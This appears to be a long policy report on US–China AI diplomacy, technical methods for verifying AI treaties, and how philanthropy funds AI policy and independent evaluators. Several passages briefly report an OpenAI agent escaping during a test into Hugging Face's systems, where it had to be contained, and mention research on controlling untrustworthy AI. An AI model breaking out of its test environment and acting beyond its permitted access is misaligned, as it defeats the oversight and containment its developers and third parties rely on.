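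Access is more doubtful, especially in Washington. Kissinger had heard the arms control experts' arguments before he took office, whereas Kahl joined the Brookings talks after leaving the Pentagon. Hass and R. David Edelman, another American participant, worked for Obama. Their contacts probably count for less under Trump than they did under Biden, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund learned from its Iran talks how quickly officials can stop listening to a team when the president changes. A group can still be worth keeping together for the next administration, but a donor should expect little from it until then.

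In China, persuading one leader may be enough, as it was in the Soviet Union. Xi already speaks about AI safety, and gave it one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai in July, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026). The experts therefore do not have to persuade him that the risk exists, but it is much less clear whether they can influence what China will agree to do about it.

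The biggest gap is the lack of a detailed proposal. Both governments have now endorsed the general principle of human control and promised an incident channel without working out how to use it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Experts could draft these details, list which events each side must report, such as an AI system attacking computers abroad without orders, and test the list in war games like Schneider's. Officials in a hurry could adopt such a draft more easily than the Venice plan. As a first step, Xiao has suggested that the relevant agencies in each country name emergency contacts.

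### Companies, speed and trade

The Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons and employed or consulted most of the physicists who understood them, so scientists only needed to persuade the leadership. AI, by contrast, is mostly a commercial product. Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on it, and Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the authority.

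Xiao gives an example from 2026. During a test, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's engineers contained the agent with help from an open model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company. Neither government could have reported such an incident over a hotline until a company told it what had happened.

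Talks between state-linked scholars therefore miss many of the people who matter. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, so the Brookings group has at least one personal link to companies. But companies have their own reasons not to share what they know. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* noted that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to a model it considered too risky to release. The refusal was understandable, since the model was unusually good at hacking, but it shows that an American official could offer China little in talks about that model without the company's agreement.

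AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The American case against missile defences remained valid for the eight years between Udaipur and the ABM Treaty. The Brookings–Tsinghua group began when people were alarmed by a program that played Go, and by its seventh year it was discussing how terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. A proposal for testing a particular kind of model could be out of date before officials read it. Simple rules about human decisions should last longer, which may be one reason the nuclear principle was accepted.

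Rapid progress in AI can also change minds without any dialogue. In January 2025 Hass said that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical than the Americans that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. By September 2026 Xiao could point to public remarks on AGI by the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two of China's leading AI companies. Discussions with Americans may have contributed to this shift, but the progress of China's own models is a simpler explanation.

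Trade makes the politics harder too. The superpowers of the 1960s did not sell each other missile parts, but American companies sell AI chips to China, and the US government restricts those sales. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad. Bessent, who promotes the dialogue, had suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies a few months earlier. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Either government could therefore use progress on safety to bargain over tariffs or chips.

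Suspicion of espionage also limits who will attend. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to take part without fearing for their future travel or their reputations. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quotes a complaint that senior Western figures have become much harder to bring into direct talks with China on AI. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. In 2026 a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

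Pugwash also met with suspicion, but it gave scientists from rival states a rare chance to talk. Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers within days of publication and can use many of each other's models, so they learn less about the technology from private meetings than Pugwash scientists did. They can still learn how the other side's officials think, which they can't get from papers.

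### The case against the talks

Opponents argue that such talks help China while it catches up. Chinese participants work mostly for state institutions and cannot openly contradict their government, and a friendly meeting lets Beijing present itself as responsible. Participants can also bring Chinese demands into a discussion meant to be about safety.

Xiao's own proposals give this argument some support. She recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If American officials followed this advice, China could delay export controls by agreeing to regular meetings. Xiao's colleague Sun told reporters that China probably hopes Washington will separate AI governance from "technological containment".

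The events of November 2026 suggest that talks pose little danger to export controls for now. The Trump administration tightened chip controls in the same week as the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the two countries' fragile détente, so in this case the controls were a greater threat to the talks than the reverse.

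Former American officials argue that the talks give Washington useful information about China's advances and weaknesses in AI (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But the Chinese side can learn about American AI in the same way, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from a careless remark. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, accepts that governments may have good reasons to keep their offensive AI capabilities secret. Participants can limit the risk of revealing too much by discussing accidents, definitions and procedures, as the Brookings–Tsinghua group mostly has, and avoiding how to build better models.

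Edelman's main argument for unofficial talks is that governments can deny any connection with them, so experts can try out an idea and officials can drop it without embarrassment. He adds that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies". His account of how the talks might help is reasonable, but he takes part in them, and he claims only that they should produce better ideas, not that they offer more access than diplomats have.

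The other objection is that the talks change nothing. Both governments can praise human control because nobody can check whether they practise it. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, made a related point about cyberspace. He said states agreed on rules of behaviour there but could not verify compliance, and then accused each other of breaking them. Better verification might help with AI, but the dialogues have not produced any new methods.

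Setting up a communication channel does not guarantee that both sides will use it. The American and Chinese armed forces already have a hotline, but US officials complain that China has often not answered it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Unofficial meetings can give experts that habit at low cost, but the officials who would have to answer an alert need it more.

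## Research on verifying AI agreements

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit frontier AI, each would need to find out what happens inside the other's data centres, where companies train and run their models on specialised chips. Researchers started on this problem before any government asked them to. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a firm that builds verification equipment, traces the field to a paper published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

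### What inspectors would have to find out

Most proposals focus on compute, because chips are much easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

An agreement could limit the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, require governments to declare where their chips are, or set conditions on the use of a model, such as safety tests before a company releases it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at RAND, reduces all such rules to two questions. Inspectors need to know whether the computers a state has declared did what the state says they did, and whether it has others it has not declared. The study covers only projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, so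 the checks it describes would not affect small companies or universities.

Two papers from 2023 set the direction of this work. In one of them, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could use them to check that the declared run had produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

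In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, looked for precedents for verifying AI agreements. Nuclear and AI inspectors both have to watch companies as well as governments, protect secrets and keep track of equipment that also has peaceful uses. Governments did not yet treat AI as a serious security problem, so Baker expected them to accept less expense and intrusion than for nuclear weapons, but thought this might change. Since then American and Chinese leaders have started to discuss AI at their summits, though neither country has offered to let the other inspect anything.

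### The arithmetic of a large training run

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare any training run of 10^27 operations or more, and a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days. The developer's chips can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. They spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they work at 40 percent of full speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

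10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^27 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 320,000 chips

Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, the network and the cooling. The whole site therefore draws about 450 megawatts, a little under half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

It would be very hard to hide all this in one place, because the developer would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, connect the site to the grid and get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips. That many chips fit in a small building, but they need large cooling equipment that would look out of place on most buildings of that size. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and a state trying to conceal a site might be able to hide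 a larger one.

| Version of the example | Chips | Power | Likely to show up in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations in 90 days at one site | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Yes |
| The same run over a year | 80,000 | 110 megawatts | Yes |
| Better algorithms need a tenth of the operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Yes |
| Better algorithms need a hundredth of the operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Doubtful |
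| The original run across 100 sites | 3,200 at each site | 4.5 megawatts at each site | Doubtful |

Better algorithms are the more serious problem for a check based on the size of a training run. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the operations, the run falls far below the limit and no longer has to be declared. Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips for 90 days, and a site that small looks like any other commercial building.

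A developer can hide the buildings by scattering the run over many sites, but it still has to obtain 320,000 chips. In that case, records of who bought the chips matter more than satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched only about 15 percent of the total to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, enough for three runs like the one in the example if a single owner had them all.

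Electricity records can also mislead inspectors, because cryptocurrency mines run day and night, as AI data centres do. The United States has 137 known mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. An inspector can infer from a 450-megawatt load that someone is running a very large facility, but not what it is for.

### Keeping track of the chips

Governments could close part of this gap with a registry that recorded each new chip at the factory and tracked it to a known data centre. Because few factories can make the chips, this is probably the most practical of the proposals. It would not cover chips already sold, but those would matter less each year as they became outdated.

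The US government already has a reason to want such a system, since it restricts chip exports to China and needs to know where the chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several methods. Inspectors can visit a site and look at the chips, an established but intrusive practice. A less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have caused the delay.

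The paper suggests that export controls could be a trial for the checks a future treaty would need. The technology would transfer well, but Chinese officials would first meet these checks as a way to enforce American restrictions on their country, which could make them less willing to accept the same equipment in a treaty.

### Finding out what the chips did

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what their owners use them for. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, which they call layers, and think each could eventually catch violations on its own. States could use security features inside the chips to record what each chip does. They could also tap the network cables that connect the chips, or use sensors to measure how much power the chips draw, and compare the results with what the operator declared. The other three layers, which depend on people,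 are programmes that protect whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start them soon. But they fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Features inside the chip would give the most detailed record, though a government has to trust that a rival has not tampered with the hardware. According to the LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify*, American and Russian negotiators spent decades on arms control without finding a chip design that both sides would trust.

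That post explains a proposal by the researcher Naci Cankaya, which tries to get round the problem with an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics that copies the light signals leaving a data centre. A computer belonging to the inspecting state turns each of the model's responses into a short code, and only these codes leave the building. Any change to a response would produce a completely different code, but the code reveals nothing about the response itself.

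Later the inspectors pick some responses at random. In a sealed room on the site, the operator loads the model and the original request, and the inspectors' computer repeats the calculation to check whether it produces the same code. The computer also checks that the request was allowed. The inspecting state learns only whether each response passed.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of the responses broke the rules, 300 random checks would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing them all. If 300 checks find nothing, the inspectors can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the responses break the rules. If 10,000 checks find nothing, they can be equally confident that fewer than 0.03 percent do.

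This offers limited reassurance. If every response takes about the same amount of computing, 1 percent of the work at the example site is 10^25 operations in 90 days, the entire limit in one of the treaty proposals. Inspectors would need thousands of checks rather than hundreds. The calculation also assumes that all the traffic passes through the splitter and that the chips give exactly the same answer twice, which they often do not.

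Cankaya designed the system for models that are already in use. Training is harder to check. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so repeating one part of a run could occupy most of the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device for recording a data centre's traffic. It does not cover undeclared computers, so the method would have to be used alongside a registry or satellite images.

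Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could check things that network monitoring cannot detect, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that developers usually let evaluators ask a model questions but not examine its weights or training data. Confidential computing could give them more access. With this technique, a chip keeps the data secret while it runs a program that both sides have read, and the evaluators see only the result. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial secrets, but doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, the two governments might need a neutral data centre that they guard together. A foreign government would also have to believe that the evaluators were independent of the company.

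### How soon the methods could work

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which kinds of AI agreement states could verify. They made the pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms would improve fast. They concluded that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, but not rules about what data centres compute. They expected those rules to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Even then, they saw poor prospects for verifying agreements on AI weapons, because armies would not let a rival look inside the weapons.

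Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warned that states could probably evade the chip-based and network checks until researchers made substantial progress. Both groups have an interest in showing that the problem is solvable but hard enough to need funding.

Five years may also be too long. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

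### Why computers are harder to check than weapons

Comparisons with nuclear treaties often confuse two kinds of check. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's inspections, which verify that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, from the checks that rival states make on each other's weapons. Checking compliance with a rule that data centres may serve customers but not train new models resembles the IAEA's task. A limit that binds the United States and China equally is closer to an arms control treaty, and each government would want its own evidence that the other was complying.

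Nuclear inspectors also rely on physical measurements that experts on either side can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm. An inspector can recognize a missile as a weapon, but the same chips can be used to design a medicine or a cyberweapon. Even an inspector who knew the exact size of a training run would not know whether the model was dangerous.

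*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. This is a problem for both nuclear and AI agreements, but it is worse for AI. Counting missiles reveals little about how to build them, while detailed records of a training run could show a competitor how to copy it. Better AI could make the problem worse still by helping a rival extract more from whatever inspectors collect. If a state then hides more to protect itself, it leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

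In Daley's own example, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size, and monitors would check the declarations. This would require less of the two governments than a limit, since both could go on developing AI, and they would be less likely to be surprised. But it works only if neither government expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that did would lose its advantage by giving warning, and no instrument could make the agreement attractive to it.

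The most ambitious proposals would restrict research itself, because better algorithms can make a limit on chips pointless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic filters over everything people ask the models in monitored data centres. That would be far more intrusive than counting missiles, and many companies would refuse it even if their governments agreed.

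Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for an AI treaty organisation that would monitor continuously and send inspectors only when something looked wrong. This approach makes sense for computers, which can change tasks in seconds, whereas a missile base looks much the same from one month to the next. But it requires permanent instruments in the data centres, which governments are likely to resist more than any other part of the proposal.

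### Who pays for the work

No public total seems to exist for private spending on AI verification. One grant on record went to Epoch AI, whose chip figures appear above. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. That is slightly more than the NRDC's first-year estimate for its seismic project before inflation, but about two-fifths as much after adjusting for it. In October Coefficient Giving added $22.7 million in general support.

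The tracker helps locate large data centres but does not show what they compute. Engineers have begun building equipment to show this. Amodo is testing a system on a rack of Nvidia chips that taps the network and repeats calculations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster and lets a government-funded outside team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This account comes from the developers, but the arrangement is good because the people who judge the equipment do not work for the company that makes it.

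Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit, inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to the others. All of them wanted the test to succeed, and Britain and Anthropic are not rivals. The demonstration shows that the software works between cooperating parties, but it does not show that the software would stop a state from cheating.

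No rival states appear to have tried anything similar. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper of 24 November 2026, is the closest they have come. It discusses how the two countries might turn safety commitments into specific claims that each could check. Shih, Song and their colleagues, who include Lu Chuanying, call for research on methods that both sides trust, but say that the options vary in maturity and need further testing. Lu had complained that states could not verify promises about cyberspace. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, published the paper, so the dialogues have at least helped to put a technical agenda in writing.

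### What the seismic stations suggest

The foundations that paid for the 1986 seismic stations in Kazakhstan had instruments that already worked. Seismologists had used them for years, and the US government had paid for much of the science through Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting nuclear tests that began in 1959. AI researchers have satellite images, power meters and ordinary network taps, but they do not yet have proven ways to turn the readings into evidence against a state that is trying to cheat. A donor today would therefore be paying for development as well as a demonstration, and development takes longer and may fail.

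The seismic signal from a nuclear test was also much harder to control. A country can muffle a small underground explosion but not a large one. A data centre that draws 450 megawatts is just as hard to hide, but from outside it looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms further weaken the signal from AI training by shrinking the site that a forbidden run would need, whereas the seismic signal from an explosion of a given size did not weaken from year to year.

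In 1986 Gorbachev wanted foreign scientists in his country, but no government has publicly invited a rival to put instruments in its data centres. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither measure involves letting anyone in. Panda thinks politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expects the same for AI. American employees of AI companies may want verification tools, but their companies own the data centres and would also have to agree.

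A private pilot could still be useful, because the NRDC project mattered less for its measurements than for showing that Moscow would accept foreign instruments. American and Chinese universities could each set aside a few servers to run a public model, so that neither side would have secrets to lose. Visiting engineers from each country would attach monitoring devices to the other's servers. The hosts would declare what their servers were doing while secretly breaking some rules made up for the exercise, and the visitors would try to catch the violations. Both teams would agree beforehand to publish the results, including any violations they missed.

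Such a test might cost a few million dollars, mostly for engineers' time. The organisers would need legal advice because American export controls may cover some of the equipment. They would be wise to brief both governments early, as the NRDC briefed the State Department. If officials refused, the teams could hold the first round in a third country. That would test the equipment, but it wouldn't show whether either government would let it in.

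A test on a few servers could show how much the monitoring reveals, though it would not prove that the method works on 320,000 chips. The 1989 Black Sea measurement revealed more about the Soviet warhead than the American scientists had expected. Engineers could safely use a public AI model to find out whether power readings or network records reveal as much about a model.

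## Paying for AI policy experts, and the independence of the money

Companies employ many of the people who understand frontier AI, and governments struggle to keep the few they hire. Much of the independent policy work, such as testing monitoring equipment or drafting a list of AI incidents for governments to report, therefore depends on grants. Donors have far more to give than the nuclear funders had, and more of the money is likely to come from fortunes made in AI.

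### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, which is more than seven years of private nuclear funding at the worldwide rate of about $45 million a year given in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. One $160 million grant, to a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, is larger than MacArthur's whole Big Bet on nuclear weapons.

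Policy gets only part of this money, and Coefficient Giving gives no subtotal for it. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety research took $157 million in 2025. The remaining $194 million or so covered security and training as well as policy. Policy grants are closer in size to nuclear ones, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance.

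Two of the old nuclear funders, Ford and MacArthur, are also among the ten foundations in Humanity AI, which MacArthur describes as a $500 million programme over five years. Carnegie is not a member. The programme covers the arts, work, education and democracy as well as security. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first pooled grants, worth $8 million, and a further $10 million for an open call. Longview, which also makes nuclear grants, runs a smaller fund that paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

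The OpenAI Foundation is a different kind of donor because it is the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year on health research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", OpenAI's term for preparing society for the effects of AI.

Much more money may come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each owns about 1.8 percent of the company. If they still own that much, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June. The pledges are not legally binding, and the value of the shares could fall.

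### Philanthropy, lobbying and elections

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. The table multiplies these quarterly figures by four. Some of its rows overlap, and the larger lobbying figure includes lobbying on subjects other than AI.

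| Money | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Over $1 billion in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all subjects | At least $1 billion a year |
| Humanity AI | $100 million a year |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | $15 million a year |
| All private nuclear funding | $45 million a year |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $30 million a year |
| Lobbying by 11 technology companies and their associations | $80 million a year |
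| AI super PACs | $79 million for the 2026 elections |

Nuclear donors had far less money than the governments they hoped to influence, whereas AI donors spend more than AI companies spend on registered lobbyists. That comparison makes AI donors look stronger than they are, because most of their money pays for research, while all the lobbying money goes toward persuading officials. Companies also have knowledge that officials need, and they can offer it without paying anyone.

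AI companies, executives and investors have also given over $180 million to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

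Their main fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores in the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

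Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the Public First network, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education work, other donors can put their money into campaigns.

### What the grants buy

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grants that resemble those nuclear funders made in the 1980s. Coefficient Giving pays the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security for research on chips and on protecting AI models from theft. It also supports a centre at Georgetown University that collects data on the chip industry for officials. Its grant to a Stanford professor produced Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that evaluators use to test new models before release.

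It also funds training. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 students and professionals about AI safety, and some of them now work at the United Nations and in government. MATS, which pairs young researchers with mentors, began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant and five fellows. It now runs several groups a year of about 100 people each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

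That figure has the same weakness as the Belfer Center's list of influential alumni. MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many of those it admits would probably have found such work anyway. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses in the letter that his wife works there.

### Fellows in Congress

Fellowships put trained people into government more directly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient funded, paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico investigated Horizon in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Critics objected that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said that licences for advanced AI, which some in the network favoured, would protect leading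 companies with ties to the funder.

MacArthur had already funded nuclear fellows, and they had not visibly brought the two parties closer. Fellows also work for politicians, who can ignore their advice.

Later events suggest that the network was less powerful than the headline implied. In May 2024 the senators leading on AI published a plan that asked for more research money but did not propose licences. Horizon kept placing fellows. In December 2026 Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* covered three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, one of which would require approval before release, but none had become law. The fellows may still have improved the drafting of bills, which would be hard to see from outside.

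The critics had a stronger case on disclosure, as they had in the dispute over Ploughshares and the Iran deal. A lawmaker's constituents should be able to find out who pays the person advising on a bill.

### Two state laws

Outside groups played a more visible part in state AI laws. California's SB 53, by State Senator Scott Wiener, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

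Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop and promote a bill. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by Wiener that went further, making developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders included the president of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Hewlett's nuclear grantees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it.

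The Nunn–Lugar Act passed in a similar way, after a broader plan had failed and respected experts had explained the problem. The California experts probably made the second bill easier for Newsom to sign. But Wiener had wanted a law for years, and nobody appears to have traced a clause of either state's law to a particular grant.

Voters were also hostile to the industry. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes came after both state laws and were more about buildings than AI safety, but they suggest that politicians had reasons of their own to act.

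### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest result of recent philanthropy is that independent evaluators already existed when companies became willing to give them access. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

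METR used the access quickly. On 5 November its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing is consistent with METR having influenced the announcement, but Anthropic said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

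Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The NRDC's seismologists had a similar problem in Kazakhstan, where Soviet officers sealed the instruments before each nuclear test. METR was better off because it saw the evidence and could publish its conclusion.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had already turned to Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient funds, to help analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Ben Smith (2026) asked Berger, the CEO,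 whether a group like Redwood would exist without philanthropy. "That specific infrastructure clearly would not," Berger replied.

Berger has an interest in that answer, but it is probably right about Redwood, which worked on controlling untrustworthy AI systems long before companies urgently needed that work. It is less clear that nobody else could have done the job. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models, though Berger says they have trouble keeping staff. The companies also had their own motives for inviting scrutiny, including the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of regulation.

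A company can withdraw the access it grants. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Grants can help train the auditors, but the law will have to define who counts as independent.

### Donors with shares in the industry

The large nuclear foundations got most of their money from old fortunes in cars, steel, oil and insurance, and they did not get richer when a government bought more missiles. If Benjamin Wilson is right, some of the experts were less independent because they had ties to weapons contractors. In AI policy, the donors themselves can have a conflict of interest.

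Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about Pugwash's funding, co-founded Coefficient's predecessor and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led the latest revision of the company's safety policy.

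That policy recommends reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself has pointed out that this independence is difficult, because the company's employees mix socially with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review it.

Transformer, which names Coefficient as its main funder, asked several of these groups about their funding rules. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

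Even a strict rule leaves a gap, because an Anthropic founder could give to a large philanthropic fund that then supports an evaluator. The evaluator would receive no money directly from Anthropic, but its budget would depend on Anthropic's share price. Evaluators could close the gap by asking intermediaries where each grant's money came from and publishing the answer.

Donors can also shape the field simply by choosing whom to fund. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A funder could turn PauseAI down because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or cannot happen, so the refusal alone does not prove Elmore's charge. But if the main donors all reject groups that want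 to slow the companies down, lawmakers will hear less from those groups, whatever the donors' motives.

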